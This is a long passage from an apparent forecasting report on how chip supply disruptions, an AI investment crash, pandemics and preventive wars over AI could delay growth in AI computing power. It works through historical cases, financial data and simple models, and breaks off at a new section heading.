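| Thai floods, October 2011 | Factories making hard drives and their parts | Capacity largely restored by mid-2012 | Drive shipments fell by almost a third and prices jumped |
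| War in Ukraine, March 2022 | Plants supplying about half of the neon used in chipmaking | Other producers filled the gap within about a year | Very high neon prices, but no widespread production cuts |
| Iran war, February 2026 | About 30 percent of world helium supply | Not restored after nine months | Higher prices, but no broad production cuts |

The time a factory takes to recover is a poor guide to how much harm its shutdown causes. The Naka factory was back to normal in little more than half a year, yet carmakers had to cut production because they couldn't easily use another company's chips. Ukraine's main neon plants stayed shut, but neon from China or South Korea works just as well once it is pure enough. TSMC's factories are much more like Naka than like a neon plant, because their chips are also hard to replace with another company's.

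### What makes a shortage survivable

Stocks give companies time to find another supplier, and they last much longer in a partial disruption than in a total one. If a factory holds S months of normal purchases and a share r of its usual supply keeps arriving, the stock lasts

S / (1 − r) months

A factory with two months of helium in stock can keep running for almost seven months if 70 percent of deliveries still arrive, but for only two months if none do. Asian chipmakers needed less than seven months to make the United States their main source of helium.

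Rich buyers can also outbid others, but only while the remaining supply covers their needs. Chipmaking uses well under half of the world's helium, so if 30 percent of the supply were lost, chip factories could in principle still get all they needed, at the expense of users such as balloon sellers. The four largest AI chip designers used more than 90 percent of advanced packaging in 2025, so they have few other buyers to outbid. If 30 percent of that supply disappeared, they would have to make at least 22 percent fewer chips, even if every other customer gave up its share. After a year, the stock of AI chips would be about 13 percent smaller than otherwise, or eight weeks behind.

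The same percentage loss can therefore have no effect on AI or a large one. Damage may stay close to zero until stocks run out or the remaining supply falls below what AI companies need, and then grow quickly. Losing 30 percent of the world's helium did almost no damage, but that result can't simply be scaled up to estimate the damage from losing all of Taiwan's chip production.

The four disruptions in the table happened within 16 years, an average of one every four years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any five years is 71 percent. The true rate is probably higher, because the table includes only well-known cases. But a trend fitted to those years already reflects their effects, so adding similar disruptions to a simulation would count them twice. The simulation can instead add explicit delays only for disruptions that outlast stockpiles or cut off something only AI companies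 use.

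## A crash in AI investment

Chip production can also fall because customers stop ordering. A crash in AI investment would leave factories and data centers undamaged, but it could set computing power back more than a year-long halt in chip production would, because spending can stay low for several years.

### From share prices to chips

A fall in share prices doesn't switch off any chips. It would reach AI progress in four steps:

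1. AI laboratories that spend more than they earn raise less money from investors, so they can pay for less computing.
2. Companies that build data centers pay more to borrow, or can't borrow at all.
3. Both groups order fewer chips, and chipmakers cut production and postpone new factories.
4. The stock of chips grows more slowly, and some months later so does the computing power available for research.

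The first two steps were already visible in late 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American stock index, reached a record high on October 6. A month later, The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that shares in CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value. Both are "neoclouds," smaller companies that rent out AI computing. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default had also reached a record high.

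By late November the Nasdaq 100 was close to a bear market, usually defined as a 20 percent fall from the peak, but AI shares then rallied, according to *Wall Street ends a chaotic week on high* (2026). On December 4 Nvidia fell about 8 percent during trading, Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported.

There is little sign of the third step so far. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters. But companies order chips long before they receive them, so shipments are a late signal, and the largest buyers' spending plans for 2027 will be a better one.

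### Crashes that start in AI and crashes that spread to it

A crash could start in the AI industry if investors decided that AI won't earn enough to pay for the chips. MSCI's *Scenario Analysis* (2026) tests a hypothetical case in which the largest data center operators spend less than investors expect. In that case, share prices fall by 13 percent worldwide and by 52 percent in South Korea, where much of the stock market depends on memory chips.

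A general financial crisis would start outside the AI industry, for example in government bonds. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), written for the International Monetary Fund, warns that higher bond yields could also lower the value of AI companies. Yields have already risen, partly because the Iran war raised energy prices and inflation. In early December the American government was paying about 5 percent to borrow for ten years. The war may therefore have hurt AI more by raising interest rates than by disrupting the helium supply.

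Forecasters need to treat the two kinds of crash differently. A crash that starts in AI is more likely if AI progress disappoints, in which case the baseline path is already slow. Adding the full delay from a crash would count part of the slowdown twice. But investors can also lose faith while AI is improving quickly. OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn of 2026, while time horizons kept growing rapidly.

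A general crisis would also damage the advertising and retail businesses that help pay for Google's and Amazon's data centers, while a crash limited to AI would mostly spare those businesses. On December 4 the S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent even though more of its stocks rose than fell.

A crash in AI shares can spread to other markets. The Bank of England warns that investors who lose money on AI shares might have to sell government bonds, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The more of the market AI companies make up, the larger those losses would be. The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025) reported that seven technology companies accounted for 33 percent of the S&P 500 in October 2025, and that the IMF considered this concentration much riskier than that of the dot-com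 bubble.

### How companies pay for the boom

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on data centers and other capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion and describes $1 trillion as likely in 2027.

Until recently the four companies could easily pay for this themselves. Their free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was $62 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at every company except Microsoft, and the twelve-month total fell by $88 billion. Another fall of that size would make the total negative.

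Companies are increasingly funding AI investment with debt. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Chipmakers and other data center operators are borrowing too. Dina (2026) reports in *‘Not everybody always wins’* that the Bank had counted about $450 billion of AI debt for the year by October 1.

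Hyperscalers have also promised to spend money they haven't borrowed yet. Faisal (2026) reports in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that the Bank of England puts their total exposure at just over $4 trillion, including existing debt, leases, guarantees and orders. Google alone has agreed to $924 billion of future purchases. These contracts would keep chip orders from collapsing at once, but would also make it harder for a company to save cash in a crisis.

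Some of the demand for chips and cloud computing comes from companies that the sellers themselves finance. The IMF reviewed 14 such "circular" deals since 2023. Investors, led by hyperscalers, put about $300 billion of equity into weaker AI companies, alongside $650 billion of debt, in return for $1.4 trillion of promised purchases. In principle, this financing could cover about two thirds of the purchases, and customers' money would cover the rest. If one of these AI companies got into trouble, its investors would lose sales and the value of their stakes at the same time. Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*, reports that a handful of companies account for most of the financing and promised purchases.

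OpenAI, whose commitments are especially large, has agreed to spend $750 billion on computing through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal target. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* that the company is trying to raise $20 billion after cutting both the amount it sought and its valuation.

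If OpenAI's revenue grew by 60 percent a year from $50 billion, it would total about $740 billion from 2027 through 2030. That would pay for the company's computing contracts only if it spent almost nothing on anything else, including staff. With slower growth, OpenAI would have to rely on investors or renegotiate the contracts.

### The case that demand supports the spending

Customers are buying AI computing about as fast as companies can supply it. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48 percent. In the spring, Google Cloud's revenue growth was 63 percent and the business had $462 billion of unfilled orders, according to Fortune (2026).

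In October, Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion, but only because other companies delivered data center capacity late. Its chief financial officer said that demand still exceeded supply. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, and its chief executive told investors that the company can fund its plan.

This is good evidence that the chips are in use, but weaker evidence that customers will keep paying for them. Part of the cloud companies' revenue and a large part of their orders come from AI laboratories that rely on investors. If those investors withdrew, some of the demand would disappear. Growth in spending by ordinary businesses that pay for AI out of their own profits would be stronger evidence of lasting demand.

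### Fiber after the telecom crash

The telecom industry crashed in 2001 even though internet usage was growing rapidly. Companies had borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable across the United States and under the oceans, partly because of a claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, or grew more than twelvefold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it doubled about once a year. Traffic kept growing at that rate through the crash, but the companies had built for much more. In 2002 the research firm TeleGeography estimated that only about 3 percent of the installed fiber was in use.

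Suppliers had also lent money to their customers. The equipment maker Lucent had committed about $8 billion to such financing by 2000, and its sales collapsed when the customers failed.

According to the trade group USTelecom, American broadband companies' capital spending fell from almost $120 billion in 2000 to less than $60 billion in 2003. In 2022 it was still about $102 billion, even without adjusting for inflation. Orders can return after a crash but may take decades to reach their old level.

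The cables stayed in the ground and kept working under new owners. Global Crossing, which ran a worldwide fiber network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion, and a Singaporean company later bought a majority stake for $250 million. In a series of internet bandwidth prices compiled by the network specialist William Norton, a megabit per second cost $675 a month in 2000 and $75 in 2005. The price fell by about 25 percent a year before the crash and about 36 percent a year after it. Cheap bandwidth helped make services such as YouTube possible.

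AI chips would also keep running after a crash, and creditors would have good reason to sell or rent them out rather than leave them idle. Unlike in a production halt, rents would probably fall, so a laboratory that still had money could rent more computing for its research. However, low rents could lead owners to retire old chips early.

Fiber lasts for decades, and better equipment at each end lets the same cable carry more data, while chips become outdated within years. A surplus of chips would therefore be worth much less by the time demand returned. There was no such surplus in late 2026, when nearly all the chips that had power were in use. Spending would have to grow faster than demand for some time before AI companies had a surplus comparable to the unused fiber of 2002.

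### Earlier collapses in AI funding

AI research has lost its funding several times before, in periods known as AI winters:

- In 1966 American government agencies began to withdraw from machine translation after spending about $20 million on it, because an official review found the results poor.
- In the early 1970s Britain cut AI research at most of its universities after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill. The American defense research agency canceled a speech recognition program at Carnegie Mellon University that had cost $3 million a year.
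- In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for AI programs, collapsed when cheaper general-purpose computers became as fast. The industry had been worth about half a billion dollars.

Computers improved throughout these collapses because banks, offices and armies kept buying them, so AI researchers could wait for cheaper machines. Some of the ideas behind today's AI date from the second winter, including early neural networks that read handwritten digits using little computing power by modern standards.

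A crash now would differ from the first AI winters because AI companies are now the main customers for the hardware they use. If their orders fell by half, the makers of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory would have few other buyers and might cancel new factories. The first AI winters are therefore poor evidence that AI hardware would keep improving on schedule, although chip technology in general did after the crash of 2001.

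### An example with spending cut in half

Suppose that AI companies halve their spending on chips, hold it there for two years and then increase it at the old rate. Normally, additions to the stock of chips grow 2.5-fold a year. A dollar buys about 30 percent more computing power each year, so spending has to grow about 1.9-fold a year to sustain that growth. If the stock is 1 when the crash begins and no chips are retired, companies would have added 1.5 in the first year and 3.75 in the second without the crash.

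With spending halved, additions are 0.52 in the first year and 0.68 in the second. That is 65 percent and 82 percent less than they would have been without the crash. The first-year drop is more than 50 percent because spending would otherwise have grown.

The table compares this crash with a one-year production halt, using the same stock formula as before. After the halt, output resumes at 30 percent above its old level. The last column shows a milder crash in which spending returns to its old level as soon as the two years end.

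| Years after the shock begins | No shock | One-year production halt | Spending halved, then slow recovery | Spending halved, then quick recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 39.1 | 20.0 | 6.6 | 11.1 |
| Eventual lag | None | 0.7 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |

The production halt leaves the world with fewer chips at first, but after about 19 months the crash has reduced the number more. Ranking shocks by how much production they stop would therefore give the wrong order for any milestone more than a few years away.

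The capability delay shows the same reversal. If λ in Ord's equation is 0.5, a milestone that needs only better software and was due one year after the shock comes about six weeks late in the crash with a slow recovery and three months late in the halt. One due after five years comes 21 months late in the crash and eight months late in the halt. Milestones that need larger training runs would take longer in both cases.

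After two years, the stock would be nearly 14 months behind if companies spent half of what they spend now, but only about seven months behind if they spent half of what they had planned for each year. If spending then returned to its old trend, the lag would gradually disappear.

Lower chip prices could also soften the crash. Nvidia sells its chips for far more than they cost to make, so it could cut prices to win orders. If spending on chips fell by half and prices fell by 25 percent, companies could still buy two thirds as many chips as before. But lower chip prices wouldn't reduce what companies pay for buildings and electricity.

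### Who could keep buying

The largest companies could keep spending even if nobody lent to them. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies generated roughly $700 billion in cash over the past year before capital spending, almost as much as they plan to spend in 2026. They could continue at about that level if their sales held up and they stopped buying back shares and paying dividends. Most telecom companies in 2001 had no comparable source of cash.

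But keeping spending at the 2026 level isn't enough to keep the stock of chips growing at its old rate. If spending stayed flat for two years and then grew at the old rate, the stock would eventually be 1.4 years behind its previous trend, about twice the lag after the one-year halt in the table. The companies may also choose to cut spending anyway. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 percent in a day after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had doubled, and shareholders may not tolerate many more such falls. Which companies survive a crash would also matter, mainly for who leads in AI.

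Governments might also step in, as the United States did in 2025 when it took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel. But replacing half of the four companies' planned spending for 2026 would cost about $365 billion a year. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that high debt and inflation leave governments much less room to respond to shocks than in the past, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) makes a similar point about debt. The US Federal Reserve cut interest rates sharply in 2001, but in early December investors expected it to raise them.

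Political support for a rescue isn't certain either. AI shares fell in November after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centers, according to Stanciuc (2026), *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 percent of the American data center capacity expected in 2028.

One year of flat spending is a reasonable mild case for a simulation, and eventually leaves the stock of chips 0.7 years behind. Two years of flat spending, with a lag of 1.4 years, could serve as the middle case, in which lenders withdraw but the largest companies keep investing. The severe case is the slow recovery in the table, with a lag of 2.2 years. It requires the largest companies to lose faith in AI as well, because they could easily fund half of their current spending from their own cash.

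## A pandemic

A pandemic can affect AI by reducing research hours, disrupting supply chains and changing demand for computing. Covid-19, the best measured case, reduced scientists' research time by about a quarter in the spring of 2020 and contributed to a three-year chip shortage, but the supply of AI chips kept growing as fast as before. A much deadlier disease could do far more damage, and Covid-19 is weak evidence about how much.

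### Who lost research time

*Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 4,535 heads of research groups in the United States and Europe in April 2020, about a month after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Their average working week had fallen from 61.4 hours to 54.4. Research time fell by 24 percent, much more than total hours, because teaching and administration took almost as much time as before.

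Biologists and chemists, who need laboratories, lost 30 to 40 percent of their research time. Mathematicians, computer scientists and economists lost the least. Losses differed between fields by up to a factor of four, which suggests that computer scientists lost roughly 10 percent.

Differences between individuals were much larger than differences between fields. Scientists with a child under five lost about 16 percent more of their research time than otherwise similar colleagues, and women lost about 4 percent more than men. A closed workplace made little difference, but 91 percent of the scientists worked at institutions that had closed, which left few others for comparison. The hours an AI laboratory loses in a pandemic may therefore depend heavily on whether schools and nurseries stay open.

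Scientists soon regained most of their lost working hours. *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2021) repeated the survey in January 2021 and found that they were working only 2.2 hours a week less than before the pandemic. But they had started far fewer projects. Among the roughly two thirds who did no research on Covid-19, publications fell by 9 percent in 2020, submissions by 15 percent and new projects by 36 percent, or about one of the three projects a scientist starts in a normal year.

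The drop in new projects was similar across fields, so computer scientists probably started fewer projects too. Gao and colleagues suspect that scientists were finishing old work and that the full effect on publications would take years to appear. They also found about 5 percent fewer new pairs of co-authors on papers unrelated to Covid-19, which fits the idea that people need to meet to start something new. However, the scientists chose whether to answer the survey, and those whose work suffered most may have been more likely to answer.

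Some groups recovered more slowly. *Continued impact of COVID-19 pandemic on clinical and translational science early-career researchers* (Mayowski, Meagher and colleagues, 2022) found that 74 percent of the young medical researchers surveyed reported that the pandemic affected their research in both 2020 and 2021.

### Writing software from home

University scientists are an imperfect guide to AI companies, whose staff mostly write software and run experiments on remote computers. *How Does Working from Home Affect Developer Productivity?* (2020) compared the daily records of developers at Baidu, a large Chinese technology company, when they worked at home and in the office. Working from home had mixed effects on measures of productivity such as the number of code changes and code reviews, but it lowered productivity on large projects. That is a bad sign for AI laboratories, because training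 a leading model is a very large project.

*A Tale of Two Cities* (2020) describes another study, in which developers' productivity and well-being declined after they began working from home. The paper also notes that the Baidu developers' output may have varied less at home than in the office. Neither study suggests that software work came close to stopping.

### The chip shortage

High demand, rather than a fall in production, was the main cause of the chip shortage that lasted from 2020 to 2023. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* reports that chip factories ran at more than 90 percent of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, well above normal. For the chips that buyers found hardest to get, median demand was as much as 17 percent higher in 2021 than in 2019.

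The shortage also had causes that predated the pandemic or were unrelated to it. Equipment for making older kinds of chips was already scarce before 2020, and electric cars and 5G phones needed more chips than the products they replaced. Factory fires, winter storms, energy shortages and Covid-19 shutdowns then interrupted production.

Buyers' median stock of the scarcest chips fell from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five in 2021, so an outbreak that closed a chip plant abroad for two or three weeks could also stop an American factory. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 than expected.

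Data-center chips were much less scarce than car chips. The worst shortages were in chips made with older processes, at 40 nanometers and above, which cars and medical devices use. *Nanomodular Electronics* (2023) explains that chipmakers were reluctant to build more factories for these chips because demand for them has always gone up and down, and many companies expected it to have fallen again by the time a new factory opened. They were more willing to invest in the most advanced chips, for which demand kept rising.

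Nvidia's results show the difference within one company. According to *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*, its data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2022 was 71 percent higher than a year earlier, while its automotive revenue was 14 percent lower, partly because carmakers couldn't get enough parts. Supply problems also affected data-center chips to some extent. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $2.5 billion to $9 billion in a year because suppliers were taking longer to deliver, and RCR Wireless' *Nvidia reports record Q4, FY21 revenue on strong data center growth* reports that Nvidia's chief financial officer acknowledged continuing supply constraints.

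### Demand for computing

Lockdowns moved work, school and entertainment online, which increased demand for cloud computing. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2021) says its data-center and gaming businesses both benefited as people worked, learned and played at home. Data-center revenue rose by 124 percent in the year to January 2021, to $6.7 billion. Part of the growth came from buying Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, but without any of Mellanox's revenue it would still have been about 69 percent. Data-center revenue grew another 58 percent the following year, mostly from chips for cloud computing and AI.

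Nvidia had also just launched a new generation of chips, so it's impossible to tell how much of this growth came from the pandemic. But the pandemic didn't cause a slump in data-center spending. Credit also remained available, at least to strong companies. Nvidia borrowed $5 billion in March 2020, while stock markets were crashing.

### Whether AI left its trend

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips grew about 2.1-fold in 2019, 2.5-fold in 2020, 2.4-fold in 2021 and 2.6-fold in 2022. It might have grown even faster without the chip shortage, or more slowly without the extra demand. Since the trend shows no pandemic dip, lowering a forecast based on it to account for a future pandemic wouldn't count the same losses twice.

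The evidence on training runs is less clear. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, held the record for training compute for more than 14 months. Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, used about eight times as much compute, according to Epoch AI. If the largest runs had grown fourfold a year, they would have reached that level about four months earlier.

The pandemic may have caused some of this delay, but there are other explanations. GPT-3 was almost three times as large as any earlier model in the data, and long gaps between records also happened before the pandemic. For example, a Google translation model from September 2016 held the record for 19 months. Epoch AI finds that growth in the largest language models slowed around mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest AI models of other kinds and could no longer grow just by using a bigger share of the available computing power.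 By March 2023, GPT-4 was back within the range implied by growth of four- to fivefold a year. Any delay from Covid-19 was therefore probably temporary and a few months at most.

### What has changed since 2020

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so losing the same number of human hours might slow research less than in 2020. But writing code was among the easiest work to do from home. People still do much of the work of choosing projects and finding collaborators, and the launch of new projects suffered most during Covid-19. Automation may therefore protect AI research less than one would expect from the share of code that AI writes.

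If AI did all of the research, as it might late in takeoff, a laboratory could keep working with most of its staff at home or ill. A pandemic would then slow progress mainly by reducing the supply of chips and electricity. Chip factories, power plants and construction projects still need workers on site, and AI depends on them much more than it did in 2020. If builders had to stop work for two months, chips could pile up in warehouses until there were enough buildings and power to use them.

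AI companies already use almost all of the world's advanced packaging capacity, so an outbreak that closed Taiwan's packaging plants for three weeks would reduce AI chip output by about three weeks' worth.

Slow equipment deliveries could cause a longer delay. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) notes that some chipmaking tools still took 24 to 30 months to arrive in late 2022. Existing factories can keep working while equipment is late, but new factories open later, so chip output grows more slowly for years after the outbreak ends.

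More demand for AI could also take chips away from research. For example, if a laboratory uses half its chips for research and half to serve customers, a 20 percent increase in customer use would reduce its research computing by 20 percent until new chips arrived. The extra revenue would help the laboratory buy more chips only if factories could make them.

### A much deadlier pandemic

Covid-19 can't show what would happen if a disease killed a large share of the working-age people it infected. During Covid-19, most power plant operators, truck drivers and chip factory workers kept going to work, which allowed everyone else to stay at home. In a much deadlier pandemic, many of these workers might refuse to go in, and the damage could be far greater than the number of deaths would suggest.

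Absences could stop a factory even if most of its workers came in, because some jobs require specialists. Suppose a factory needs ten specialist teams, and each has a 10 percent chance of being too short-staffed to work on a given day. If the shortages are independent, all ten teams are available on only about 35 percent of days. Companies could train workers to cover for one another, but probably not quickly for the most difficult jobs.

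Failures of essential services could be worse. A chip factory needs uninterrupted electricity, clean water and regular deliveries of gases and chemicals. Data centers need fewer workers but also depend on the grid. A long power failure would stop both chip production and the chips already installed, and having AI do the research wouldn't help.

Chipmakers might keep some factories open by having staff live inside them. A factory that normally rotates four crews could run with two, each working 12 hours a day, while the other two isolated at home and waited to replace them. But workers might not agree to leave their families during a deadly outbreak, and a single infection could spread quickly among people who eat and sleep in the same building. The factory would still need materials and spare parts, and its suppliers would need healthy workers too.

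### A mild and a severe case

The mild case below is based on Covid-19. Human research hours fall by 10 percent for six months and by 5 percent for the next six, and chip factories lose one month of output to closures. In the severe case, research hours fall by half for six months and by a quarter for the next six. Chip factories stop for three months and then run at half capacity for six, so they lose six months of output in total. The severe figures are guesses, because no recent pandemic provides a better basis for them.

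The third column shows the estimated effect of the lost hours on software progress, using Greenblatt's rule that the speed of progress is proportional to labor^0.55 when computing power stays the same.

| Case | Human research hours lost over a year | Software progress lost | Chip output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 7.5% | About 2 weeks | 1 month |
| Severe | 37.5% | Almost 3 months | 6 months |

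These estimates assume that AI doesn't make up for any of the lost human work, so they probably overstate the loss of software progress. But hours may be the wrong measure if new projects matter most. Treating the 36 percent fall in new projects as an equal loss of research labor for a year would raise the estimated loss in the mild case from two weeks to more than two and a half months.

A reasonable range for lost chip output is zero to two months in a mild pandemic and two months to more than a year in a severe one. Some of a simulation's severe runs should also shut down part of the installed stock of chips for a few months to represent power failures. The historical rate of epidemics as intense as Covid-19, 1.7 percent a year, suits the mild case. The 0.25 percent rate for epidemics like the 1918 influenza is a starting point for the severe case, though it doesn't include engineered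 pandemics.

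## Shocks that AI progress itself makes more likely

Under a fixed hazard rate, a war or a crash is equally likely in every year, however far AI has advanced. This could be badly wrong near takeoff, because a government might attack to stop a rival's AI project, rapid progress might inflate a financial bubble, and better AI might help someone create a dangerous virus. These shocks are endogenous, so a forecaster has to estimate how their rates change as AI improves.

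### Why a declining state might attack

The best-developed theory concerns preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival to keep it from becoming stronger later. War is destructive, so both sides could in principle do better by agreeing to the division of land or influence that they expect a war to produce. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they may fail to agree. A state that is growing stronger can promise to keep its demands modest, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it has the advantage. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

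Fearon calls this a commitment problem. It can cause a war even when both governments understand each other's strength and motives perfectly. The declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded, because the peace it would have to accept later may be worse than fighting now. In 1914 German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilize their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but it couldn't have made the promise binding.

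In Fearon's model, the rising state would win a war with probability p₁ now and p₂ later. The declining state attacks if

δ × p₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − δ)²

where c is its cost of fighting and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the later period. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning will go from 50 to 80 percent, and governments discount the future by 5 percent a year. If the change is one year away, δ is 0.95 and the left side is 0.26. The right side is only 0.0025 times the cost of war, so the declining state attacks unless the war would be ruinous. If the change is ten years away, δ is about 0.6 and the left side falls just below zero. Ten years of generous concessions then outweigh the later loss, and the declining state keeps the peace however cheap a war would be.

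The size of the shift matters too. Powell (2006) considers a war that destroys a share d of whatever the two states are fighting over. If they care enough about the future, the declining state fights when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the coming rise in its rival's chance of winning. If war would destroy 20 percent, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, because a probability can't rise by more than 100 points.

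Both formulas assume that the declining state sees the shift coming and that fighting now would secure its position, but neither assumption is certain to hold with AI.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will disable rival AI projects that threaten them. A rival's superintelligence would endanger a state's survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If each superpower expects its rivals to sabotage any bid it makes for superintelligence, all of them should be deterred from trying.

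*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible attacks that escalate from hacking and tampering with models to destroying data centers or the chip supply chain. Deterrence based on such attacks would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and could sabotage it. The paper cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's, and the American cyberattack on North Korea's. Of these targets, only North Korea had nuclear weapons to retaliate with at the time, so the precedents are imperfect guides to what the United States and China would dare to do to each other.

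Sabotage might also become harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects learned to resist hacking and other covert attacks, deterrence would rest only on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient. That should make attacks less tempting, but those that still happen could be more violent.

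Supporters of an American race to superintelligence can't easily dismiss the danger of war. Katzke (2025) points out that the case for racing usually rests on the assumptions that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If those assumptions are right, the state that is losing the race has a strong reason to attack.

Data centers can also be attacked without a preventive motive, in wars that aren't about AI. Iran, for example, hit Amazon's sites in March 2026 and threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate data center in the United Arab Emirates, according to *AI Sovereignty* (2026). In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND notes that data centers could also be attacked in a war over Taiwan. A forecaster should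 count such attacks as part of the ordinary risk of war, which exists with or without an AI race.

### How much AI raises the odds of war

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the odds of war to "rise substantially" if AGI is on the way. They imagine a Russian government that sees American AI about to wipe out its exports and military power. They put the chance that war delays transformative AGI beyond 2043 at 30 percent, assuming that it would otherwise be on track. Over the twenty years from 2023, this is a hazard rate of about 1.8 percent a year. That is not much above the 1.2 percent for great-power wars since 1945, although the 1.8 percent covers only wars that delay AGI past 2043.

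RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash are less worried. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they consider the probability of war low in absolute terms and think a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If so, the risk of war may keep rising after the first country develops AGI, and a simulation shouldn't return that risk to its earlier level at that point.

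Leaders may fail to see the shift. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction. The paper considers a preventive attack much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Nuclear weapons might not rule out such an attack, since the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. The newsletter Import AI infers from RAND's work that teaching policymakers how powerful AI could become might make war more likely.

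Even a government that believes in AGI may prefer to wait. Mueller suggests that China could let American companies reach AGI first, steal what it can and then put the technology to use faster.

A successful strike might not delay a rival much, because software is easy to copy and a country can spread its chips over many sites. By the earlier estimate, destroying half the installed chips at the start of a one-year takeoff would delay its end by about four months. That is a small gain for a government risking nuclear war, unless it expected to overtake its rival in that time or could keep striking.

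In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI won't overturn nuclear deterrence. Disarming a nuclear rival would require destroying its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. The operation would have thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could test it beforehand. Missile defense wouldn't be enough either, because a country can smuggle a bomb across a border. In Powell's condition, nuclear weapons therefore raise the share that war would destroy and limit how much AI can improve a country's chance of winning.

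This seems to be the strongest reason to expect peace, but it holds only if leaders accept it. Mueller stresses that governments act on what they believe about AI. A leader who wrongly feared that a rival was about to neutralize their country's nuclear weapons could still strike first.

### What the history of preventive war shows

Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Yet *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls large and rapid economic shifts in power "exceedingly rare." A forecaster needs to know how often a shift in power leads to war, and that frequency could be low even if Taylor is right about how often wars have preventive motives.

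Most large shifts in power come from military investment, which other states can deter by threatening to attack. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) shows that peace prevails if a state can see its rival's investment perfectly, because the rival knows that going ahead would provoke an attack. If the investment is hard to detect, the rival may try to finish a weapon before anyone notices. Other states know this and may attack on suspicion alone, sometimes when the rival isn't building a weapon.

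AI looks uncomfortably close to the second case. Satellites can find a large data center, but they can't show what software is running inside it. Uncertainty could still raise or lower the risk. Leaders should be less likely to attack if they doubt that superintelligence is possible. Once they take the possibility seriously, not knowing how close a rival is to building it could make them more likely to attack.

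### Crashes, engineered pandemics and weak cryptography

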